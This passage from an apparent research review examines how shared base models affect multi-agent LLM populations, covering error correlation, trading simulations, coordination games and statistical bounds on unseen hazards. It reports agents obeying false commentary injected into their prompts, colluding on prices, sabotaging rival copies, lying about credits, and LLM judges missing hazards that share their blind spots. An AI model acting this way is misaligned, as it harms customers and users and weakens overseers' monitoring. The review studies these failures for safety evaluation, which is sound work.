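The model-family part is common to agents whose models share an architecture and training. The shared-environment part affects every agent whatever its model, and the individual part is noise. If the three parts are uncorrelated and have variances σₐ², σₚ² and σ_ξ², the correlations are

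same family: ρ = (σₐ² + σₚ²) / (σₐ² + σₚ² + σ_ξ²)

different families: ρ = σₚ² / (σₐ² + σₚ² + σ_ξ²)

For example, if the model family accounts for 30 per cent of the variance, the shared environment for 20 per cent and individual noise for 50 per cent, two agents from the same family have a correlation of 0.5 and two from different families 0.2. Mixing families can remove at most the family part. The designer may create some of the shared-environment part by accident. In the simulated market, every agent started with the same portfolio, so agents reached their cash and stock limits at similar times. Ross and colleagues identify this as the main source of the shared-environment part.

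To measure the correlation, the researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that differed in the price gap, recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per scenario, removed the corrective part and correlated the residuals for all 21 pairs of models. The risk floor was 0.010 and the variance for a single model was 0.021, which implies an average ρ of about 0.5. Copies of one model may be more alike than these different models were. But averaging five answers removes some random variation, which makes the models look more alike than single orders would.

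Pairs of more capable models had more similar residuals, whether the researchers measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. Sharing a provider made no detectable difference. The trend with capability is plausible, but the statistics overstate the evidence for it because the regression treats all 21 pairs as independent. Each model appears in six pairs, so one unusual model changes six data points at once. The two measures of capability can also give very different rankings. Among the models the paper lists, GPT-5.4 nano has the second-lowest MMLU-Pro score and the third-highest Arena rating.

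The market simulation ran for 100 rounds. The share's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the run and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Language-model traders saw the price, its recent history, their own holdings and a noisy estimate of the true value. The other traders, called *noise traders*, bought and sold at random. The price rose when agents bought more than they sold and fell when they sold more. The researchers replaced more and more noise traders with agents running on a single model, and repeated this with three different models.

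Pricing error, the average distance between the price and the true value, fell steadily as the proportion of language-model traders rose. The table shows the error that remained when every trader was a language model.

| Model | Strength of correction (λ) | Remaining pricing error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

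The model that traded most strongly against a wrong price left the smallest pricing error. Each new agent replaced a noise trader, so some of the overall improvement may come from having less random trading. Even so, when its information was accurate, a population running on one model brought the price closer to the correct value.

The researchers then added eight pieces of false commentary to every agent's prompt in every round. Each claimed that the estimate of the true value was 25 to 30 per cent too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure. When all the traders were language models, pricing error reached five to seven times its level in a market of noise traders alone. When the true value rose, agents often sold when they should have bought. The share of orders that moved the price in the right direction was 42 per cent for Sonnet, 54 per cent for Haiku and 68 per cent for Gemini.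 With vague, mixed commentary instead, it was 100 per cent for all three.

This experiment is better evidence about shared input than about shared models. Every agent read the same commentary, and populations on three different models all failed, so a population that mixed the three would probably have failed too. In the formula, the commentary is a shock to the shared-environment part. The commentary also told agents what to do, so the result partly measures how readily these models follow instructions in what they read.

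The simulations used five seeds for each condition with accurate information and three with the commentary. Those are enough seeds to show a fivefold increase in error but too few to rank the models reliably. Ross and colleagues varied the proportion of language-model traders but not the population size, so they have not tested their prediction that the risk floor persists as agents are added.

Other evidence on whether AI traders herd is mixed. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. This is compatible with the results above, because a common cause can make agents act alike even when they ignore one another.

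### Rewards for matching and for differing

Some tasks reward agents for doing what others don't. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) studies one such task and finds that results can improve greatly when firms take into account that their rivals see the same ranking, instead of simply hiring the top-ranked candidates. Agents that share a model would likewise have to predict what their copies will do and choose something else, often without communicating.

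*Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 models and 301 people. Respondents were asked for examples on 12 topics, such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others were rewarded for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, or a different one. The table shows how often two respondents gave the same answer.

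| Condition | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for matching or differing | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Reward for the same answer | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Reward for different answers | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The researchers call the similarity in the first row *primary* monoculture, because it exists without any incentive. The changes from that row show *strategic* monoculture, in which agents become more or less similar depending on what is rewarded. The number 1 made up about 6 per cent of the models' answers when nothing depended on matching and 79 per cent when matching was rewarded. Models are better than people at coordinating on the same answer, but worse at giving different answers.

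The models recognised in their written reasoning that they needed an obscure answer, but two copies that reason in the same way can arrive at the same one. They were able to produce other answers. When the researchers had each model list up to 100 valid answers and pick one at random, copies agreed only 12 per cent of the time. A higher temperature also reduced agreement, but it did so in all three conditions, so it made matching harder as well. Models varied widely in how often their copies agreed when rewarded for differing, with 11 per cent agreement for DeepSeek-R1 and 93 per cent for Gemma 3 27B.

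Some newer models do much better. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing one-round games against copies of themselves. The study scored results from –1 (the worst joint result) to 1 (the best), with 0 as a benchmark based on Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In games that rewarded players for choosing differently from each other, several small open models scored below –0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86.

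Copies with identical prompts could not have achieved that. If each copy chooses the first of two options with probability p, they choose differently with probability 2p(1 – p), which is at most one half and so no better than the benchmark. Something must have distinguished the copies, such as their labels as Player 1 and Player 2. Sharing a model then helps, because both copies can use the labels to work out the same rule about who does what. It is unclear whether this extends to populations, because Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the games with four or more agents because of the cost, and most of the small models did poorly in those games.

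Larger groups appear in Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, who used the *minority game*. In each round, 11 agents choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side gain a point while the rest lose one. The researchers mixed a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a weaker one, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Suppose weaker agents lean towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε, and each stronger agent chooses the opposite side with probability q. The stronger agents profit until there are enough of them to crowd that side, at a share of the population equal to

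f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q – 1)

The estimates from the experiment, ε = 0.039 and q = 0.737, give f* = 0.14, or between one and two agents out of 11. A single stronger agent scored 0.11 points per round more than the weaker ones, but this was within the margin of error. Two or three stronger agents had no advantage, and six scored 0.33 points less than the weaker ones. When all 11 used the stronger model, each lost 0.40 points per round on average. Eleven agents flipping coins would lose about 0.25, since the winners are always a minority. The study used one pair of models and at most three seeds per condition. Six agents following any shared rule would also tend to crowd onto the same side, so the reversal does not show that the stronger model was predicting the others.

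*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) seems to contradict this. Seven agents competed for a resource that could serve only some of them. When it was scarce, populations with mixed models overloaded it more often than a baseline of identical agents did. But the baseline was calculated by assuming that each agent flips its own weighted coin, so those agents shared a model without acting alike. Identical agents that could learn from experience, and so could herd, did worst. The language models were also old and tiny, with at most 410 million parameters, so this is weak evidence about current agents.

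### Copies with conflicting instructions

Copies of one model also have trouble acting differently from one another on longer and more realistic tasks. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a software project in which 30 agents on the same model started work at the same time. Eighteen of them chose the same name for their branch, a separate line of work on the code. In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and quickly flooded it. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

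Agreement can also benefit the agents at other people's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and still matched one another's public prices to the penny when they had no direct communication. This kind of coordination keeps prices stable but makes customers pay more.

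Information that all copies share can outweigh better information that only one of them has. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favoured the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running the other models. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly.

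Copies of the same model can still come into conflict when their goals are incompatible, as an Anthropic experiment showed. Three copies of one model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. With every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to interfere with one another's work. Some runs ended when one copy shut the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some in a truce. Others were never settled.

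The outcome depended heavily on the model. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, although in some of them one copy had first stopped the conflict by force. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

Agents that share a base model can therefore still come into serious conflict. The copies had the same training, but their instructions set them against one another. Anthropic did not report results for trios of different models, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether copies fight more or less than agents built on different models would.

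### Conditions that decide the effect

Whether a shared model steadies or destabilises a population depends first on the agents' goals. When agents have conflicting instructions, running them on one model does not make them cooperate, and the outcome depends on how that model responds to opposition.

When agents have compatible goals, a shared model helps them if the task rewards acting alike, though it may harm people outside the group, as it harms customers when sellers fix prices. It hurts the agents if the task rewards acting differently, for example when they compete for limited capacity, unless a label, a role or private information gives each copy a reason to do something different from the others.

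If the task is to get a fact right, such as the value of a share, the effect of a shared model depends on whether the shared input is accurate. Agents that perform well on accurate information may not do so when the information is false.

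## How a single-model simulation can hide hazards

Researchers tend to conclude that a hazard is unlikely if it never appears in many runs of a simulated population. When every agent runs on the same base model, those runs can support that conclusion for the model used but still provide almost no evidence about AI agents in general.

### From "never seen" to "unlikely"

Suppose a team simulates a marketplace 300 times on one base model, looking for agents that defraud one another, and finds none. To conclude that fraud is unlikely, the team needs four premises:

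1. The records of the 300 runs contain no fraud.
2. If fraud had occurred, the team would have noticed it.
3. The simulated agents and their surroundings resemble the ones the conclusion is about.
4. Each run gave fraud a fresh, independent chance to occur.

If all four hold, the rest is arithmetic. Let p be the probability of the hazard in one run. The chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound on p at 95 per cent confidence is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

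p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs the bound is 0.99 per cent. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the number of clean trials needed for other bounds: 29 for 10 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent.

In a monoculture, the runs are not independent evidence about agents on other models. A new seed changes the random choices but not the model's training. If that training made the model averse to fraud, the same aversion affects all 300 runs. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean result on one distribution of tests puts no limit on the rate of harm in another unless there is a reason to link the two. A single-model simulation tests only one model, so applying its clean result to other models requires such a reason.

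Kaur also warns against counting the wrong unit as a trial. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, each depending on the last reply, has carried out one trial. By the same reasoning, a run with 1,000 agents and 100 rounds is one trial, not 100,000, because the agents respond to one another throughout.

### Counting runs and counting models

Take the extreme case in which the base model alone decides whether the hazard occurs, so that some models produce it in every run and others never do. The first run then settles the matter for that model and the other 299 add nothing. The team has made one draw from the set of models. With m models drawn at random, all of them clean, the bound on the share of models that produce the hazard is

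1 − 0.05^(1/m)

Suppose models are drawn at random from a population and none of them shows a particular hazard. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the share of the population that would show it is 95 per cent after testing one model, 45 per cent after five and 14 per cent after 20. Getting the limit below 1 per cent would take 299 models.

A bound of 95 per cent means that a single clean model cannot rule out the hazard occurring in 95 per cent of models. Even if it did, a team picking one model at random would have a one in 20 chance of picking a harmless one. The bound does not mean that the hazard is likely.

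The formula assumes that the team never misses the hazard and that it picks models independently and at random from the set its conclusion covers. In practice, designers choose models that are cheap or familiar. Models from different companies also make many of the same errors, so five models are probably equivalent to fewer than five independent draws, and the true bound is looser than 45 per cent. A team may have other reasons to think that models behave alike, such as similar training, but it has to argue for those separately.

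Most hazards probably depend partly on the model and partly on chance. The beta-binomial model used earlier for cases of varying difficulty also works here, with models in place of cases. Each model has its own hazard rate, and p is the average over models. The *within-model correlation*, r, is 0 if all models have the same rate and 1 if each model always or never produces the hazard. After k clean runs on one model, the chance that the next is clean too is

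[(1 − p)(1 − r) + kr] / [1 − r + kr]

Multiplying these chances for k = 0 to n − 1 gives the chance of n clean runs on that model. The table shows the value of p at which the chance of 300 clean runs falls to 5 per cent.

| Within-model correlation | One model, 300 runs | Five models, 60 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.01 | 2% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 13% |
| 1 | 95% | 45% |

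Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the usual bound too low by a factor of nine. Adding runs of the same model helps little. At a correlation of 0.5, ten times as many runs lower the bound only from 44 to 34 per cent, while spreading the original 300 runs over five models lowers it to 13 per cent.

The choice of unit matters in the same way outside simulations. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) checked whether a stricter grading setup would reject code fixes that the original setup had accepted. It rejected none of the 59 fixes it could have affected. If the fixes are independent, the upper bound on the rejection rate is 4.95 per cent. But the fixes came from only 25 programming tasks. If only the tasks are independent, the upper bound on the share of tasks with a rejection is 11.29 per cent.

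Comparisons between models suggest that the within-model correlation can be high. In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues ran the same simulated town on four models. The agents on Gemini 3 Flash committed 683 crimes (assaults, thefts and arson) in 15 days. Those on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed none, and those on Grok 4.1 Fast were all dead within four days. The researchers repeated each world several times, and the counts varied but each model's broad outcome stayed the same. A team that used only Sonnet could have repeated the simulation many times without learning that agents in the town might commit arson.

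*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for which all the bounds can be calculated. Seven agents running on the same model played 15 rounds of a *public goods game*. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group's members. Groups do best when everyone contributes, but an agent in a large enough group earns most by contributing nothing. Agents could join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. The researchers counted any contribution of five tokens or fewer as free-riding.

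Four models without extended reasoning (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B) never free-rode in five runs each, a total of 2,100 decisions. A researcher who tested only these models and treated every decision as independent would put the rate of free-riding below 0.15 per cent. Treating each run as one observation raises that bound to 14 per cent, and treating each model as one raises it to 53 per cent. The study also tested *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Agents on one of them, o1-mini, free-rode in 69 per cent of their decisions. Four of the nine models and settings tested (44 per cent) produced at least some free riders, a share that only the bound based on models would have allowed. These percentages are weak evidence about current models, because the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025 and two of the nine had a single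 run. Treating decisions as independent would be the same error with any models.

### Agreement mistaken for confirmation

A simulation can also contain a hazard that nobody notices. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, describes how this happens when agents check one another's work. People treat agreement between reviewers as evidence that the work is sound, but reviewers that share a flaw also agree on the mistake, so the record of a failure looks the same as that of a successful check.

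Agreement among reviewing agents is weaker evidence that a plan is safe when their errors are correlated. Suppose one plan in ten is dangerous, and each agent approves every safe plan but mistakenly approves 10 per cent of the dangerous ones. A plan with one approval then has a 1.1 per cent chance of being dangerous. Ten approvals from independent reviewers would reduce that chance to about one in 90 billion. With an error correlation of 0.7, under the same beta-binomial model as before, ten approvals reduce it only to 0.4 per cent.

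A dangerous plan that passed in this way appears in a simulation log as a proposal followed by ten approvals, so a researcher who searches for disputes, warnings or reversals will miss it. Gradient Institute recommends treating unanimous agreement on an ambiguous or novel question as a warning sign. This is easy to do, but it cannot distinguish a shared mistake from a question that was easier than it looked. A more direct test is to insert some plans already known to be dangerous and count how many the agents approve.

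Adding reviewers that run on other models helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models shared a developer.

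### Judges with the agents' blind spots

Long simulations produce more text than people can read, so researchers often use a language model, the *judge*, to search the log for hazards. If the judge runs on the same base model as the agents, or a closely related one, it may fail to flag behaviour that the agents accepted.

Kim and colleagues tested how shared errors affect judging. They used the most accurate model from each of several developers as a judge, grading the other models against its answers. Whenever the judge and a graded model gave the same wrong answer, the judge marked it correct. As a result, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer. They underestimated stronger models because they marked correct answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

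Missed hazards change the bound directly. If the judge notices a hazard with probability d, a run looks clean with probability 1 − dp, and the bound becomes

p = [1 − 0.05^(1/n)] / d

After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the hazard rate is 2 per cent if the judge catches half of all hazards, and 10 per cent if it catches a tenth. If the judge shares the blind spot completely, *d*, the share of hazards it catches, is zero and the runs give no bound. Researchers can estimate *d* by giving the judge logs that contain known hazards, a test Kaur calls a *positive control*, but few developers report one.

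The evidence on whether judges are lenient towards their own model family is mixed. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), where models handled customer complaints, each of four judges favoured its own family most, although the effect was much smaller for GPT-5 than for Llama 3.3 70B. *GAUGE* (2026) found that a Claude judge gave Claude agents an extra 0.75 points on a seven-point scale relative to a GPT judge, but that both ranked the agents in nearly the same order. The similar rankings are reassuring for someone choosing the best agent, but a search for hazards depends on the judge noticing a single bad event, and a judge can rank agents correctly and still miss one.

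*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) measured how often judges accepted failed attempts as successes. With the simplest judging method, GPT-5-mini accepted 37.5 per cent of failed attempts by agents of its own family and 10.7 per cent of those by other agents. Some of that gap arose because the family's failures were harder for every judge to spot. After adjusting for this, the estimated extra leniency was 11 percentage points. Across all six judging methods, it was about 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A Qwen judge was stricter with agents of its own family than with others. A model shared by judge and agent is therefore a reason to test the judge, but not proof that it misses more failures.

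Checking a model judge's findings against records that involve no judgement can catch some of its errors. In Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash search the logs for deception, then checked its findings against the town's ledger of credits. The world run on Claude had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent told others it had run out of credits and asked for a gift when the ledger showed it still had some. The judge also flagged truthful reports of theft and arson as inventions. Of its 28 findings in the mixed-model world, 12 held up. A ledger can only confirm or reject what someone thinks to check, so the researchers treat their totals as minimums. They add that the judge came from the same family as the agents in the Gemini world, where they confirmed five cases.

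### Types of behaviour that never appear

Some hazards start only when an agent behaves differently from the rest, such as by taking from a shared resource while others hold back. In a single-model simulation, these hazards cannot start if the model never produces such an agent.

*Same Method, Different Task* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) looked for different types of agent in a population of 540, with 180 agents each on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. Groups of four agents on the same model shared a stock of materials for eight periods, and each agent could request up to 36 units per period. In one version, the prompt described the payoffs but nothing carried over between periods. In another, each agent had a reserve of 50 units, used 20 per period to keep operating and left the game permanently if the reserve ran out. A third version left out the description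 of the payoffs.

After the game, each remaining agent stated how much it would request for ten levels of the other agents' average request, a method economists also use to classify people. An agent that requests less as others request more is a cooperative type, because it protects the stock, and one that always requests the maximum is a free rider.

When the prompt only described the payoffs, 92 per cent of the Claude agents, 95 per cent of the Nova agents and all of the Llama agents were the same cooperative type. None of the 493 agents that completed the questionnaire in all versions was a free rider. In the experiment that introduced the method, which used a different game, about 30 per cent of people were free riders. At that rate, 76 per cent of groups of four would contain at least one free rider, but none of the simulated groups did.

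The study's design explains part of this. The program granted every request in full, even when the stock was empty, so no agent could harm another and there was nothing to free-ride on. Downes and colleagues acknowledge that the environment alone could account for the absence of free riders. But in the version with reserves, 22 to 32 per cent of agents, depending on the model, ran out and left the game because they had requested too little, although requesting more would not have harmed the others. The agents seem to have followed the story in the prompt, in which restraint protects a common stock, instead of the rules the program applied.

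The agents also differed from one another in some conditions. When Nova's agents had reserves to protect, only 51 per cent were the cooperative type, 27 per cent requested more when others did, and the rest fitted no type.

The remedy depends on why the free riders are missing. Downes and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict text has nothing at stake in the situations it describes, and that only training with real consequences would produce the full range of human types. If so, changing the prompts will not be enough. Alternatively, the model may favour one typical answer. Varied personas might then bring out the missing types, but the researchers gave all agents in a given condition identical prompts and did not test this. At least one language model, o1-mini, does free-ride, so running a second model may be the easiest remedy.

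A simulation can match a group's average behavior without reproducing the differences between its members. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) compared simulated groups with people who had played the same cooperation game. The simulations reproduced the overall pattern of cooperation, but the agents differed from one another less than the people did, whether they ran on Llama 4 or Qwen3 32B.

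### Failures between different models

Other failures arise only when agents running on different models interact. In *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations*, Saab and Abdallah (2026) had ten agents try to agree on one of ten made-up words. In each of 200 rounds, the program paired the agents and rewarded both members of a pair if they had chosen the same word.

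With random pairing and some memory of earlier rounds, groups whose agents all ran the small model Yi-1.5-6B ended on a single word in 17 of 18 runs. A group that mixed three sizes of Qwen2.5 reached agreement and kept it in all three of its runs. When the researchers replaced two of the Qwen agents with Yi agents, the group still reached agreement in every run but never held it through the last 20 rounds. Agreement held when TinyLlama agents took those two places instead.

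In a related mixture, Yi agents saw a different word from a partner on another model about a thousand times under each of three pairing rules, but switched to it in the next round only 1.5 to 3 per cent of the time, so lack of contact does not explain the failure. The models were small and each mixture was run only three times, so these results are evidence that such failures exist, but not of how common they are.

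Testing each model on its own would not have revealed the failure, however many models the researchers tried, so the bound of 45 per cent for five models does not apply to it. Five models form ten pairs, and varying the proportions creates more combinations.

A single-model simulation can also hide a vulnerability to exploitation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), agents on the reasoning model o1 earned more than GPT-4o agents in mixed groups by free-riding on their contributions. A group of only GPT-4o agents cooperates well, so simulating that group alone would not reveal the vulnerability.

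### What single-model designs do well

The best argument for running one model is that it isolates causes. Saab and Abdallah could blame the combination of Yi and Qwen only because they had also run Yi alone and seen it coordinate. Their clearest result also comes from single-model groups. None of the 45 runs without memory ended in agreement, while all 90 runs with memory reached it at least briefly. This held for each of the five models, and because each comparison kept the model constant, memory must have made the difference.

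Identical agents also make exact theory possible. Suppose 50 agents each hold one of two opinions, see everyone else's and remember nothing else. If they all run on the same model with the same prompt, the number holding the first opinion describes the whole population, so there are only 51 possible states. A researcher can measure how one agent responds in each state and calculate how the group will develop, without running the whole group. If the 50 agents are divided equally among five models, each model needs its own count, and the number of states rises to 11⁵, or 161,051. Approximate theory can still work for mixed groups. *Physics of Agents* (2026) used equations from the physics of magnets to predict the next answers of 64 agents, half on GPT-5.6 Sol and half on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with an accuracy of about 80 per cent.

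A single-model experiment is easier to reproduce, especially when the model's weights are public and anyone can keep a copy. Akkil and colleagues warn that their study can be repeated exactly only while the commercial models it used remain available. Their mixed world can no longer be repeated exactly once any one of its four models is withdrawn.

A single-model simulation also has a statistical advantage. A team with 300 runs can bound a hazard at 1 per cent for one model, but only at 4.9 per cent for each of five models with 60 runs each. If the question is about one model, spreading the runs across five wastes most of them. And if that model has a dangerous flaw, a population made up entirely of its copies gives the flaw more chances to appear and spread than one in which only a few agents have it.

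Many real deployments run on one model. A company whose support desk runs 200 copies of the same agent needs to know what those copies will do together. Adding other models would make the simulation less like the system it is meant to test. The independence premise also holds, because the conclusion is about the model the team ran.

Observing a hazard once is enough to support the claim that agents running this model can produce it in this environment, and no result from another model can overturn that. A series of runs without the hazard supports an upper limit on how often it occurs with the same model, prompts, tools and environment, provided the researchers have tested their ability to detect it. An experiment that changes one rule supports a claim about how that rule affects agents running the model.

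Applying any of these claims to AI agents in general requires more evidence. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes that a claim should be no stronger than the checks behind it, including checks with other models. Effects often change from one model to the next. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), describing the same persona in a different format substantially changed how often agents cooperated on some models but not others. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested a customer-service agent with simulated customers. Changing only the customers' model, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, changed the agent's success rate by almost nine percentage points.

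Those two models came from the same developer, so an operator cannot assume that a bound still holds after an upgrade. A company that replaces the model behind its 200 support agents has to run the simulation again.

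## Populations that mix several base models

Designers mix base models in a simulation either to make the agents' errors more independent, so ten agents provide more information than one, or to see what happens when agents on different models interact, as they do on any open network.

Whether two models' errors are independent does not show how the models will interact. Models with unrelated errors may still treat each other exactly as they treat copies of themselves, and models that fail on nearly all the same questions may still behave in new ways together. For example, no error correlation would have predicted that a group of Qwen agents stops maintaining its agreement once Yi agents replace two of its members. Researchers also need different experiments for the two questions, because they keep agents apart to measure independence but have to let them meet to study interaction.

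### How often different models fail together

Kim and colleagues made the broadest comparison, covering more than 350 models. Their figure of 60 per cent agreement on wrong answers came from one public leaderboard, but they also used a second leaderboard and a résumé-screening task. Two models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or an architecture, though Ross and colleagues found no effect of a shared developer among their seven models. The most accurate models make similar errors even when different companies developed them, so mixing companies' models gives the least protection against shared errors when the models are the most accurate.

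Kim and colleagues' 60 per cent figure measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both fail a question. It is not an error correlation (ρ), which measures whether two models fail on the same questions.

Newer studies measure ρ between models directly. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) tested 15 open models on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate roughly, and measured each error in powers of ten. The errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between two answers from different models.

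All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching at about two million. This shared bias accounts for only a small part of the correlation. The rest could come from similar training text, the way the questions are built or mistakes in the answer key. Fortuna and Bertalanič checked the key and flagged 5.5 per cent of the questions as possibly wrong, but removing those questions made little difference.

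Commercial models are no more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes all forecasters, human or AI, wrong in the same direction. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) used GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama agents to judge how prediction-market questions had turned out. When the DeepSeek agent was wrong, the Llama agent was also wrong 77 per cent of the time.

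The table lists these results alongside those of two studies discussed earlier. The last column is 1/ρ, the maximum number of independent agents that a population could be equivalent to at that correlation, however many different models it includes.

| Study | Task | ρ between different models | Limit on N_eff |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Judging how two sentences relate | 0.39 | 2.6 |
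| Begin and colleagues | Telling facts from misconceptions | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Estimating quantities | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* | Ruling on past events | 0.60 (average of three pairs) | 1.7 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Forecasting | 0.77 | 1.3 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because some studies marked answers right or wrong and others measured the size of the error. The studies also used different models, few of them recent. Even so, the limit is below three in every row, so running ten of these models would not give a designer ten independent opinions.

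### Ten agents on two models

Most mixed populations have several agents on each model, so some pairs of agents share a model and others don't. The effective number of agents depends on the average correlation over all pairs. Begin and colleagues reported that, across four small models, the error correlation averaged 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of different models.

Suppose that five of ten agents run on one model and five on another. Ten agents form 45 pairs. Each group of five contains 10 pairs, so 20 pairs share a model and the other 25 do not. The average correlation is

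ρ = (20 × 0.68 + 25 × 0.40) / 45 = 0.524

and the effective number of agents is

N_eff = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.524) = 1.75

The table repeats the calculation for other even splits. The last column shows the limit as the number of agents grows while the number of models stays the same.

| Base models | Pairs sharing a model | Average ρ | N_eff of ten agents | Limit with more agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
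| 1 | 45 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.52 | 1.75 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.43 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.40 | 2.17 | 2.34 |

Adding a second model raises the effective number of independent agents (N_eff) by 0.35, nearly as much as adding the next eight models combined. The gain also depends on how agents are split between the models. When nine agents use the first model and one uses the second, N_eff rises only from 1.40 to 1.51.

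Begin and colleagues give a more optimistic figure of 2.2 to 2.3 for mixing Llama and Qwen2.5, but 2.2 is the value for ten agents that each run on a different model. At these average correlations, a population using only two models could not exceed 1.85, however many agents it had. A particular pair of models may be less correlated than average, so designers should measure the correlation for the pair they use.

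The formula's assumption of equal variances also matters more in a mix, because adding a second model with much larger errors can make the group's average less accurate even though the errors are less correlated.

### Whether mixing improves accuracy

The most favourable evidence for mixing models comes from *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, in which Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) report that two diverse agents can match or beat sixteen identical ones. The study used three small models (Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) and seven tests covering mathematics, logic, medicine and general knowledge. The agents either voted once or debated for four rounds.

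Sixteen identical agents averaged 65.3 per cent accuracy when voting. Two agents with different models and personas reached 67.7 per cent, but when only the models differed, it took four agents to match the sixteen. The highest accuracy across all team sizes rose from 65.5 per cent with identical agents to 71.5 per cent with mixed models, and to 76.9 per cent when the personas also varied. The results for debate were similar.

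Independent errors probably don't explain the two-agent result in voting. Two voters form a majority only when they agree. If a coin toss settles each disagreement, the pair's accuracy is the average of its members' accuracies, however independent their errors are. The gain would have to come from something else, such as personas that make each agent more accurate, or a tie-breaking rule that favours the better answer instead of a coin toss. The four-agent result is better evidence for mixing models.

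The comparison also favours the mix because the 65.3 per cent is an average over three teams, one for each model. If those teams had scored 60, 65 and 71 per cent, a mixed team at 68 per cent would beat the average but lose to the best of them.

Two other studies compared mixtures with the best single model, and mixing did much worse. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that teams combining five models of similar accuracy had errors 6.6 per cent smaller than those models' own teams had. But of 4,928 mixtures, none was significantly better than the best single-model team. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families voted on three sets of language questions:

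| Question set | Nine-model vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

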